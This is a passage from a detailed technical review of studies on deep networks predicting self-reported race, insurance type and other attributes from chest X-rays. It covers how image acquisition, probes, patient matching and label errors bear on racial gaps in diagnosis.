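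This fits the idea of many cues but only weakly supports it. The researchers did not match the two sets for age or illness, and the network may not have used the differences found between them. On the system's own benchmark, its top answer was right about 47% of the time. The system also relies on a model that writes radiology reports, so it would tend to miss features that radiologists don't mention, and those features might explain a signal that radiologists can't see. The comparison also leaves out Black patients, the group at the center of the 2021 dispute.

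### A smaller study with a weaker result

Two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) had tried to identify Black patients among 1,296 people with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. Their network had an AUROC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone gave 0.61, and they suspected that the network was mostly detecting age and other correlated traits.

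The top of that interval is well below every result in the 2022 chest X-ray table, so chance in the test sample alone does not explain the difference. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method caused it. The Michigan network had first learned to detect disease in the Boston and Stanford images, which may have interfered with learning race.

The study's small size is a simpler explanation. Only 9% of the patients were Black, which leaves roughly 75 for training and 23 for testing. Networks with the same preliminary training scored 0.96 for sex and 0.97 for pacemakers, and pacemakers were as rare as Black patients. A pacemaker is a bright metal object that a network can learn to recognize from a few dozen examples. Race apparently takes far more examples, as one would expect if the signal is spread over many faint cues. The Michigan patients were also all severely ill, which may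 have hidden some differences found in a general hospital population.

### Insurance and marital status

Networks can also partly recover social categories other than race from an X-ray. In the Boston data, Jabbour and colleagues predicted whether patients were on Medicaid with an AUROC of 0.70 and whether they were married with an AUROC of 0.65. Age explains much of this, since age alone gives 0.70 for insurance and 0.58 for marriage. AuntMinnie's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* reports a similar AUROC for insurance, 0.675, from a study by Adleberg and colleagues that tested its network at urban hospitals.

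Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tested whether three networks could tell private insurance from public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). To try to remove the influence of age and disease, they used only frontal images labeled No Finding, without support devices, from patients under 65. The age limit was meant to exclude people who have Medicare because of their age. This left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. The best network scored 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. With shuffled insurance labels, the scores fell to about 0.50, the level expected by chance.

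Race does not explain the result, since a network trained only on White patients still scored 0.70 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford. Predictions from age, sex and race without the image scored at most 0.59, although the researchers supplied age only as one of three broad bands, and an X-ray may reveal it more precisely. As with race, the signal was spread across the image, and blacking out any one of nine patches barely changed the score.

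Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks detect traces of poverty, such as the effects of stress and nutrition, or differences in equipment and care. A more ordinary possibility is that they may detect ill health. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare because of a long-term disability or kidney failure, so the public group includes many people with serious chronic conditions. Some of those conditions could be visible in an image labeled No Finding. The study also mixed PA and AP views, and sicker patients are more likely to have an AP image taken in bed.

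Insurance could be one of the weak cues to race, but only a minor one. In the Boston training images, 44% of White patients and 27% of Black patients have private insurance. Even if a network were given every patient's insurance type, that information alone would distinguish White from Black patients with an AUROC of only 0.58.

### From detecting race to using it

Gichoya and colleagues present their experiments as an investigation into the cause of known racial disparities in medical AI, but none of the published experiments involves a model that diagnoses disease. They state in the discussion that "this work did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race." They then put the disparities found by earlier studies next to the new ability to detect race and conclude that this ability "could lead to patient harm." In the next sentence they move from possibility to observation,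 writing that models "appear to make use of this capability."

A network trained on tens of thousands of race labels can show that X-rays contain information about race. But a network trained to find effusions might discard most of that information, so the 2022 finding does not establish that disease predictions depend on race.

In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease and then probed its features for race. The probe predicted race with an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, but a probe can only show that the features encode those cues. The published paper omits this experiment.

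How well a probe can recover race from a disease model also varies with the setup. When Sutariya and Petersen probed a model of the same type, they got an AUROC of only 0.64 on images from Boston and 0.62 on those from Stanford. They used only frontal views and one image per patient, and kept any patient from appearing in both the training and test data. The preprint describes its own split for this experiment only as random. If that split put images of the same patient in both sets, its probe may have scored higher partly by recognizing individual patients.

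Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing whether networks use race to make a diagnosis. They built training sets in which heart failure always coincided with another attribute, such as being Black, and tested the networks on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Whether the attribute was race, age, sex or BMI, these networks did worse than ones trained without the artificial link. This shows that a network can use race as a shortcut when race perfectly predicts the diagnosis in its training data. The link is far weaker in real data, such as the Boston effusion labels, so using race would improve a network's predictions much less.

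The insurance study has the same gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that information about insurance affects disease predictions. They assume it could because the association would be easy to learn.

The preprint's warning about oversight holds even without proof that models use race to predict disease. If a model did misclassify Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not notice the pattern, because radiologists cannot see race in X-rays. A hospital could notice it by comparing error rates across recorded race groups, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits. Detecting things that radiologists miss can also help patients. In *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, an article by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California,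 Berkeley, describes an algorithm trained on patients' accounts of knee pain. It found causes of pain in X-rays that radiologists overlook more often in Black patients.

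## How image acquisition and quality carry racial information

Racial information in an X-ray can come from the patient's body, but also from how the hospital took and processed the picture, if that differs between race groups. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that Boston and Stanford imaged patients of all races in the same way. William Lotter challenged this assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). Lotter found that technical parameters of the image affect a network's race predictions, and that accounting for them reduces the underdiagnosis gap. Sutariya and Petersen cite this paper on the role of the X-ray view.

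### View, framing and contrast

For a posteroanterior (PA) image, the patient usually stands facing the detector, and the beam enters through the back. The heart lies toward the front of the chest, close to the detector, so its shadow is only slightly larger than the heart itself. Patients who cannot stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) image, often from a portable machine that a technician wheels to the bed. The beam then enters through the front, the detector is behind the patient's back, and the X-ray source is closer. The enlargement of the heart's shadow follows from the distances:

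magnification = distance from source to detector / distance from source to heart

If a PA image is taken with the source 180 cm from the detector and the heart 5 cm in front of the detector, the heart is magnified by 180/175, or 1.03. For a bedside AP image with distances of 100 cm and 15 cm, the magnification is 100/85, or 1.18, so the same heart looks 14% wider. Patients in bed also tend to breathe in less deeply, which makes their lungs look smaller.

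The field of view is how much of the body the image includes. If a technician leaves a wide margin around the chest, the lungs fill less of the picture and remain smaller after software shrinks the image for the network. Windowing sets the contrast. A detector records thousands of brightness levels, but the image files most researchers use have only 256 shades of gray. The window is the range of recorded levels that the software spreads from black to white, and a narrower window gives stronger contrast.

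Researchers can test how framing and contrast affect a network's race prediction by changing them in an existing image, but they can't turn an AP image into a PA image. Evidence on the effect of view therefore comes from comparing different images, usually of different patients, and is harder to interpret because patients with AP images tend to be sicker. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examines 112,104 X-rays from the NIH dataset. After adjustment for age and sex, AP images were more likely than PA images to be labeled with abnormalities such as effusion and an enlarged heart. The odds of a label for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, were more than three times as high. The paper attributes these differences to both imaging technique and actual illness.

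Learning to recognize the view can therefore help a disease classifier. A patient with an AP image is probably ill, so a network that recognizes the view can lower its No Finding score without detecting any disease.

### Separate thresholds for each view

If the mix of views differs between race groups, a model that responds to the view can produce a race gap without using race. Among patients with disease, a group's underdiagnosis rate is

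underdiagnosis rate = PA share × PA rate + AP share × AP rate

where each rate is the share of sick patients with that view whom the model calls healthy. Suppose the model misses 35% of sick patients with PA images and 10% of those with AP images, in every race group. If 60% of sick Black patients and 40% of sick White patients have PA images, the underdiagnosis rates are 25% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a gap of five percentage points can come entirely from the view.

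According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. In the example, thresholds that gave a rate of 20% in both views would remove the gap. The hospital would not need to know anyone's race, which is an advantage over the separate thresholds for each race group that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had considered.

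Using a separate threshold for each view corrects only for differences between views. Suppose instead that the model misses 37% of sick Black patients and 33% of sick White patients with PA images, and 12% and 8% of those with AP images. The overall rates are then 27% and 18%. About five points of this nine-point gap come from the mix of views, and separate thresholds could remove them. The other four come from a difference between Black and White patients with the same view, and much of that difference would remain because those patients would still share a threshold.

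Equalizing the rates across views can also harm some patients. Raising the bedside (AP) rate from 10% to 20% makes the model call twice as many sick AP patients healthy, and these are often the patients who most need attention. A developer could instead lower the rate for PA images and leave the AP threshold alone, but would then send more healthy PA patients for review.

Developers also treat the views differently for reasons unrelated to race. *CARE-X (2026)* describes a radiology model with separate AP and PA thresholds for an enlarged heart and a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), because the view changes how large these structures look. The model can work out the view from the image or take it from a label, which suggests that hospitals could adopt Lotter's correction without unusual data or new equipment.

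### Predicting race from shades of gray

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether brightness alone reveals race. They used 104,444 frontal X-rays from health systems in Indiana, Georgia and Minnesota, and 194,383 from the Boston dataset. For each image, they recorded the percentage of pixels with each of 255 gray values, excluding pure black. These percentages don't show where in the image each gray value appears. The best model, a set of decision trees, distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77.

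That figure overstates how well gray values predict race within any one hospital. The AUROC was 0.66 without the Boston images and 0.60 on the Boston images alone. Black patients account for 18% of the Boston images but 40% of the others, so in the combined data, recognizing where an image came from helps to predict race. Predicting race only from whether an image came from Boston would give an AUROC of 0.63 (calculated from the study's image counts). Gray values could well reveal the source, because hospitals process their images differently.

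The AUROC of 0.77 may also be a misprint. The results table gives the decision-tree model an accuracy of 68.5%, although calling every image "not Black" would be right 75% of the time. A neural network on the same data has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.68, nearly the reverse. If the table swapped the decision-tree model's two entries, its correct AUROC is about 0.69.

The result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Gichoya and colleagues, who got an AUROC of 0.50 from average pixel values for different tissues. An average hides the spread of values, so an image whose pixels are all 125 has the same average as one that is half 100 and half 150, even though their counts of gray values differ. Also, on the Boston data, which both teams used, the AUROC to compare with 0.50 is 0.60, not 0.77. The full set of gray values carries only a little racial information that the averages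 lose.

The source of this information is less clear. Black patients' images had more dark pixels, with values between 10 and 65, which Burns and colleagues associate with the background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs. The difference could come from a wider field of view, which would add background; a different build, which would change the amount of muscle; or a different exposure, which would shift many pixels at once.

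To separate the patient's effect on the image from the machine's, one experiment used images from a single model of X-ray machine at Emory, with the settings held constant. The table shows how well a neural network distinguished Black from White patients in these images by gray values alone.

| Images from one machine model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All settings | 0.65 |
| Same tube voltage | 0.74 |
| Narrow range of exposures | 0.66 |
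| Same voltage and narrow range of exposures | 0.62 |
| Same, and only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 | 0.69 |

Holding voltage and exposure constant did not push the AUROC toward 0.50, as it should have if they were the source of the signal. However, the researchers trained each network only once, and one trained to separate Black patients from all others scored 0.40 with both settings held constant, which is worse than guessing. Differences of a few hundredths between the rows therefore mean little. Acquisition also involves more than these two settings, since the field of view can vary on a single machine.

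### Tubes, ports and bedside care

Medical devices visible in an X-ray are another possible cue, because they reflect a patient's treatment. Shen and colleagues' RadDiff system described more implanted ports in images that a network had classified as White than in those it had classified as Asian. The researchers concluded that race prediction is "largely driven by non-biological confounders" and connected this to Lotter's finding about acquisition.

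Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The differences they list include large hernias and overinflated lungs, which are features of the patient, not the imaging. When the researchers reversed the comparison to find what was more common in the Asian set, the results also included devices such as tubes and catheters. The network they studied was only about 75% accurate on three equally large groups. Most importantly, nobody erased the ports or tubes to see whether the race predictions changed.

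The main comparison leaves out Black patients, but an appendix compares images classified as White with images classified as Black. Three of the 19 differences it lists for the White set mention breathing or feeding tubes, and others mention an enlarged heart shadow and low lung volumes. Bedside imaging could produce this combination, because a patient on a ventilator almost always has an AP image, which makes the heart look larger, and lying down makes the lungs look smaller. More bedside images among White patients would therefore explain the list, but more heart failure would explain it equally well, and the White patients in the Boston data are older and have more effusions. Because the researchers did not match the patients, the analysis can suggest that acquisition is a cue but cannot show that it matters more than disease.

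### Distorting the images

If differences in framing and geometry help a network to detect race, varying them at random during training should make them less useful. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried this on 194,359 frontal images from Boston. Their software rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. Networks that trained on and were tested with distorted images were much worse at detecting race:

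| Recorded race | AUROC, original images | AUROC, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Black | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The distortions did not simply make the images unreadable. The AUROC for detecting sex hardly changed, falling from 0.992 to 0.986.

The researchers then trained separate networks to detect ten findings. Distortion lowered the average AUROC from 0.744 to 0.724, and a probe recovered less racial information from the networks' features. But the difference in error rates between race groups only fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a 5.45% reduction. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.0 to 10.0 and 0.7 to 9.7 points, overlap almost completely. Averaging a network's predictions over several distorted copies of each test image, without retraining it, reduced the difference to 4.7 points, a change that is also well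 within the uncertainty.

Training on distorted images reduced the race difference in AUROC from 0.040 to 0.035 but increased the difference in calibration error from 0.015 to 0.018. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method makes networks less likely to rely on demographic shortcuts. The drop in race detection fits that conclusion, but the error rates, which measure harm to patients more directly, give it little support.

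The large drop in race detection may have had little effect on the gap because the gap never depended much on racial information. Or the remaining information, which still predicted race with an AUROC of about 0.8 for Black and White patients, may have been enough to sustain the gap. Removing only part of the information can't show which explanation is right.

### Cropping, masking and evening out contrast

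Sutariya and Petersen changed the images in more targeted ways. Cropping cuts each image to a rectangle around the lungs, which removes most of the variation in framing. Masking instead blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. CLAHE, a form of contrast equalization, adjusts contrast separately in small tiles of the image, with a limit to avoid amplifying noise. It should reduce differences in windowing and exposure.

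For each method, the researchers trained a disease model on the Boston images five times and then trained a probe to predict race from its features. They tested on 1,430 images from Boston and 51,627 from Stanford, a hospital whose images were not used in training. The last column of the table shows the average difference in disease AUROC between race groups.

| Method | Test data | Race AUROC | Disease AUROC | Race gap |
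|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Boston | 0.639 | 0.764 | 0.033 |
| Cropping | Boston | 0.641 | 0.763 | 0.035 |
| Masking | Boston | 0.630 | 0.759 | 0.032 |
| CLAHE | Boston | 0.642 | 0.765 | 0.028 |
| No change | Stanford | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | Stanford | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | Stanford | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| CLAHE | Stanford | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because at Stanford it lowered the AUROC for race by 0.030 and the AUROC for disease by only 0.004. Masking removed more racial information but made diagnosis much worse, possibly because networks respond to the artificial edge that a mask creates.

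The benefit of cropping is narrower than these figures suggest. On the Boston images, the probe detected race just as well after cropping as before, so the model still encoded race. Cropping only made the probe, which was trained in Boston, work less well at Stanford. It may have removed cues that the two hospitals share, such as how much shoulder and neck the image shows, while the network kept using others specific to Boston.

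The size of the gap in diagnosis does not depend consistently on how much racial information is encoded either. At Stanford, masking removed the most racial information but did not change the gap, while CLAHE reduced the gap by 0.007 without changing the racial information. Cropping reduced both there, but in Boston the gap was slightly larger with cropping. These changes are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. The Boston test set was built around 35 positive cases per finding in each race group, and with so few cases a single AUROC can easily be off by 0.05.

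The unaltered model also contained little racial information to remove. Sutariya and Petersen had selected its images carefully and added random rotations and flips. They acknowledge that the same methods might have a larger effect on a model built less carefully.

### What remains when the machine and view are the same

Acquisition cannot account for most of the racial information in an X-ray. View has only two values, PA and AP, so on its own it predicts race with an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the groups' shares of PA images. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had PA images, the AUROC would be 0.60. An AUROC of 0.98 would require nearly everyone in one group to have a PA image and nearly everyone in the other to have an AP image.

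The last experiment by Burns and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained networks on whole images from the single machine model, with voltage and exposure held constant, and the AUROC for telling Black from White patients was 0.99, the same as without these controls. The machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, is portable, so nearly all of these images were probably bedside AP views. Under the same controls, a network put only 47% of patients in the right BMI category, so the networks probably did not use overall body size as a proxy for race. Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks trained on images from one type of equipment or one hospital still detected race.

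Brightness is not essential for detecting race either. Wang and colleagues applied histogram equalization to every image before training, which spreads the pixels evenly over the available shades and removes most of the differences Burns and colleagues had measured. Networks still detected race in the undistorted images with an AUROC of about 0.95. The arrangement of light and dark must therefore carry much of the information, whether it reflects anatomy, illness, posture or framing. Framing could still contribute because none of these experiments held the field of view constant.

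Acquisition more plausibly explains part of the underdiagnosis gap. A disease model could produce such a gap just by responding to the view, which is easy to recognize and closely tied to illness, and Lotter reduced the gap with thresholds that depended only on the view. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same view within each hospital, false positive rates still differed significantly by race in 102 of 117 models, compared with 114 when they ignored the view. Even that small drop may exaggerate the role of the view, because splitting the patients into smaller groups makes any difference harder to detect. The comparison shows that many race differences would remain after correcting for the view. It does not measure how much of the underdiagnosis gap would remain, because their models predict specific findings and not the No Finding label.

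## Testing whether a disease model uses the race it encodes

Many race differences remain after correcting for the view, so the racial information that disease models encode could still partly cause them. Glocker and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121 disease models from Boston and Stanford, using the same patient samples as Gichoya and colleagues. They first showed that a probe cannot determine whether a model uses the racial information it encodes. They then tried three other methods: matching the test patients, training one network on both disease and race, and inspecting the features directly.

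### What a successful probe can show

To probe a disease model for race, researchers freeze its encoder, replace the disease prediction layer with a new one for race, and train only the new layer. If the probe does no better than chance, that rules out use of race. The disease score is a weighted sum of the same features, so if it differed between race groups, the probe could copy the disease layer's weights and beat chance. A successful probe does not settle whether the model uses race, because the probe's weights may be unrelated to those that produce the disease score.

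Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with points that are either blue or orange and either crosses or circles. Each point has two features. They train a model to predict color, then train a probe to predict shape from the model's features.

| How color and shape are related | Probe for shape | Does shape matter for predicting color? |
|---|---|---|
| Color depends on one feature, shape on the other | Fails | No |
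| Both depend on both features, with different weights | Succeeds | No |
| Color and shape nearly always coincide | Succeeds | It may, because the two are hard to separate |

A high AUROC doesn't help to tell the last two cases apart, since the probe can predict shape perfectly in both.

### Networks that could not have linked race to disease

To find out how much one can infer about disease training from a probe's result, Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on encoders that could not have learned a link between race and disease. One came from a disease model trained only on White patients. Another was trained only to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. A third had random weights and no training. The table gives the AUROC for White, Asian and Black patients, in that order. The Boston figures come from the supplement to the preprint by Glocker, Jones and colleagues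 (2021), *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*.

| Encoder | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.81 |
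| Race (whole network trained) | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |

At Stanford, the probe did about as well on the photograph encoder as on the disease model, so an AUROC of 0.78 is not evidence that the disease model learned anything about race. In their preprint, Banerjee and colleagues similarly found that a probe for Black patients scored 0.86 on their disease model and 0.83 on a network trained to recognize individual patients.

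The disease encoders started with the photograph encoder's weights, so the difference between those two rows is the effect of disease training. In Boston, this training raised the AUROC by 0.03 for White and Black patients and lowered it by 0.02 for Asian patients. It may have made race slightly easier to predict there, but most of the information was available before disease training.

These controls do not show that the disease model ignores race. A prediction layer can use any information in the features, however it got there. A disease layer trained on the photograph encoder's features could rely on race, even though the encoder was never trained to detect race or disease. The controls show only that a probe's success is not evidence that the disease model uses race. The probe is still a reasonable measure of whether the features encode race, and later studies such as *The limits of fair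 medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* use it that way.

### Matching the patients

The next method keeps the model fixed and changes the patients in the test. Glocker and colleagues drew images from the test set with replacement, so the same image could appear several times, until the three race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The gap should remain after this matching if the model lowers its effusion scores whenever it detects that a patient is Black, but it should disappear if it exists because Black patients are younger.

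| | Boston, original | Boston, matched | Stanford, original | Stanford, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, false positive rate: White | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No Finding, false positive rate: Black | 25% | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Effusion, sensitivity: White | 84% | 85% | 77% | 78% |
| Effusion, sensitivity: Black | 79% | 80% | 71% | 72% |
| Effusion, false positive rate: White | 22% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
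| Effusion, false positive rate: Black | 15% | 16% | 16% | 18% |

For No Finding, the label at the center of the 2021 dispute, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients shrank from six points to one in Boston and from three to zero at Stanford. Matching the prevalence of No Finding cannot have directly narrowed the gap, because only sick patients count toward that rate. The improvement must have come mainly from matching age or from making the mix of diseases among sick patients more similar. Both explanations fit the objections Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker raised in 2022.

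Matching hardly changed the effusion gap. On the matched Stanford test set, the model missed 28% of effusions in Black patients and 22% in White patients. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity don't overlap in the original test set, which has 897 effusion images from Black patients. The interval is 68% to 74% for Black patients and 76% to 78% for White patients. The matched set gives a narrower interval only because it repeats images.

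Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. That is true at Stanford, where the matched AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, but in Boston it was 0.90 and 0.89. The Boston model ranked Black patients' images at least as well as White patients' but gave Black patients lower scores, so at the shared threshold it missed more of their effusions and raised fewer false alarms.

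### Could race explain the effusion gap?

Effusion labels are less common among Black patients at both hospitals. A model that used race as a prior would therefore lower their effusion scores, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Let R be the factor by which being White rather than Black multiplies the odds of the label. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, full use of race would shift Black patients' scores down by

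shift = ln R / (√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

in standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 1.9 and an AUROC of 0.90 in Boston, the shift is 0.35. With 1.4 and 0.87 at Stanford, it is 0.21. The table applies these shifts to the matched results for White patients, and makes the same calculation for No Finding, where the shift is upward.

| | White, observed | Black, observed | Black, if the model fully used race |
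|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion sensitivity, Boston | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Effusion sensitivity, Stanford | 78% | 72% | 71% |
| Effusion false positive rate, Boston | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Effusion false positive rate, Stanford | 21% | 18% | 15% |
| No Finding false positive rate, Boston | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| No Finding false positive rate, Stanford | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The No Finding results are very different from those of a model that uses race as a prior. The effusion gaps, however, range from half to nearly all of what full use of race would produce. The values in the last column are probably too extreme, because age accounts for some of the difference in prevalence and a model can estimate age from the image.

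Two other results make race a less convincing explanation for the effusion gap. In the first, Glocker and colleagues tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's images. Race and effusion are more strongly linked in the Boston data, so a Boston model that relied on race should have the larger gap, but its gap was smaller on both sets of images. On the original Boston images, sensitivity was five points lower for Black than for White patients with the Boston model and seven points lower with the Stanford model. On Stanford images, the gaps were five points with the Boston model and six with the Stanford model.

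Glocker and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from the makeup of the test sets rather than from biased models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because effusion labels are less common among Black patients in both training sets, so both models could have learned the same shortcut.

The second result comes from a different network, ResNet-34, also trained on the Stanford images. On matched patients, its sensitivity for effusion was 68% for Black patients and 77% for White patients, but its false positive rates were almost equal, at 20% and 21%. Using race as a prior would have lowered both the sensitivity and the false positive rate for Black patients. The observed pattern fits better with effusions that are smaller or fainter in Black patients, or with errors in the labels.

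Matching also balances only the factors that researchers include. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap between men and women in detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the Stanford data. The models did significantly better on one sex when chest drains were distributed as in the original data, but not when the same share of men and women had drains. The models' reliance on drains had apparently produced the gap without any use of sex. The effusion gap could have a similar cause, since Glocker and colleagues did not match patients on drains or X-ray view.

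### One network for disease, race and sex

Glocker and colleagues also trained a multitask model, which has a single encoder and separate prediction layers for disease, race and sex. They reasoned that if race is useful for predicting disease, learning the two together should help the network detect disease. The multitask model predicted race almost as well as a network trained for race alone, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97. But it detected effusion no better than the ordinary disease model did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.87 at Stanford, and 0.90 for both in Boston.

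They read this as a possible sign that race is not informative about disease. They also consider the objection that a disease model that already infers race would gain nothing from explicit training on it. They reply that, if so, a probe on the disease model should predict race about as well as the multitask model does, but the probe's AUROC is about 0.17 lower.

The reply shows that the disease model encodes race less strongly, but a weak signal can still affect a prediction. The AUROC for disease is also a poor test of whether race helps the model predict disease. Among Black and White patients in Boston, race alone predicts the effusion label with an AUROC of only 0.55 (calculated from the study's image counts), so even a model that used race fully would hardly improve on an AUROC of 0.90.

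Error rates are more sensitive, and in Boston they changed considerably. The table shows results on the original, unmatched test images.

| Boston | Disease model: White / Black | Multitask model: White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, sensitivity | 84% / 79% | 86% / 74% |
| Effusion, false positive rate | 22% / 15% | 23% / 11% |
| No Finding, false positive rate | 19% / 25% | 18% / 27% |

The gap in sensitivity for effusion grew from 5 to 12 points, while the overall AUROC stayed the same. Glocker and colleagues do not comment on this change, but it is what one would expect if race influences the diagnoses of a network that encodes it more strongly. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to be the cause, because results for the ordinary Boston model typically varied by less than 1 point when they retrained it. However, they do not report repeated runs of the multitask model.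 The pattern was also weaker at Stanford, where the effusion gap grew from 6 to 8 points and the No Finding gap shrank from 3 to 2.

### Looking for race along the disease direction

The last method looks inside the features. Let d be the difference between Black and White patients in the average value of each feature. Because the disease score is a weighted sum, the average score differs between the groups by

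w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄d₁₀₂₄

The two patients with equal amounts of fluid have features of 4 and 2 (Black) and 2 and 4 (White), so the differences between them, d, are 2 and −2. With equal weights, the weighted sum of these differences is zero and both patients get the same score. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 2, so the Black patient gets a higher score for the same disease. The direction that separates the races then partly lines up with the direction that separates sick from healthy patients.

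Glocker and colleagues looked for such alignment using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 1,024 features with new axes, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They plotted 1,000 images per race group from the matched Stanford test set along the first four axes. In the ordinary disease model, the first axis mainly separated images with effusion from those labeled No Finding. If race were aligned with disease, the points for Black and White patients would be shifted apart along this axis. No such shift was visible, but younger patients did cluster toward No Finding.

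In the multitask model, the first PCA axis mainly captured sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Because these axes are at right angles, Glocker and colleagues suggest that the features for race and disease may be largely unrelated. This is weak evidence, because PCA axes are always at right angles. The prediction layer can also combine all of them, so race can affect the diagnosis even if it has a separate axis.

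Plots like these can easily hide an effect large enough to matter. A drop in sensitivity from 78% to 72% takes a shift of only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and two bell curves that close together overlap by about 92%. Glocker and colleagues therefore added Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution, and corrected the results for the number of tests. These are the p-values for Black against White patients in the ordinary disease model:

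| | p-value |
|---|---|
| First axis (mainly disease) | 0.42 |
| Second axis | below 0.0001 |
| Third axis | 1.00 |
| Fourth axis | 0.17 |
| No Finding score | 1.00 |
| Effusion score | 0.00025 |

The test results are consistent with the error rates. In matched patients, No Finding scores did not differ detectably between Black and White patients, but effusion scores did. The second axis may partly explain the difference in effusion scores. Images differed strongly by race along this axis, and images with effusion also differed from those labeled No Finding (p = 0.010), so race and disease overlap there to some extent. Asian patients' No Finding scores differed from those of both other groups, although their error rates were similar after matching.

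A difference in scores alone cannot show whether the cause is race, the view or the size of the effusions. None of the experiments on the disease model changes or removes the racial information it receives, so they cannot directly establish whether its predictions depend on that information. Later work, including *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), addresses this question by subtracting patient characteristics from the features.

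Glocker and colleagues "could not find strong evidence" that the disease models use race, directly or indirectly, but they do not claim that the models ignore it. They warn that their visual method may miss weak correlations, and they say the statistical tests suggest some association between patient characteristics and the predictions. They report that the No Finding disparities disappeared after matching, which is accurate for Stanford and nearly accurate for Boston. They also report that the effusion disparity remained, and they leave its cause open.

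### Matching on labels that may be wrong

Glocker and colleagues also point out that resampling cannot correct errors in the labels. If reports omit effusions more often in Black patients, matching the groups on recorded prevalence adds a distortion, because the matched Black patients would have a higher true prevalence of effusion than the matched White patients.

A follow-up experiment shows how a model can learn such errors. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) relabeled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. They repeated this for eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, including race (White or non-White) in the Boston and Stanford X-rays.

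When the groups were hard to tell apart, with an AUROC below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Race was among the easier characteristics to detect in chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.94 at Stanford and 0.95 in Boston. A network can recognize race groups, so it can learn to miss disease in one of them if the training labels omit disease in that group.

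The probe was more informative here than in the earlier study. In models trained on the altered labels, it recovered more group information when the images contained more, but the two were not significantly related in models trained on the original labels. Comparing the two sets of models isolates the effect of the false labels, which a single probe result cannot do. But this comparison requires a version of the data without the added errors, so it cannot detect errors already in the hospitals' own labels.

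## Changing how much race a model encodes, and changing race in the image

When Glocker and colleagues trained one Boston network to predict both disease and race, its gap in sensitivity for effusion more than doubled. One network is not enough to show whether the extra racial information caused the change. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 125 networks at a time, training some to encode more information about race and others to encode less. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and use software to redraw the X-ray as if the patient had a different recorded race.

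### Turning the encoding up and down

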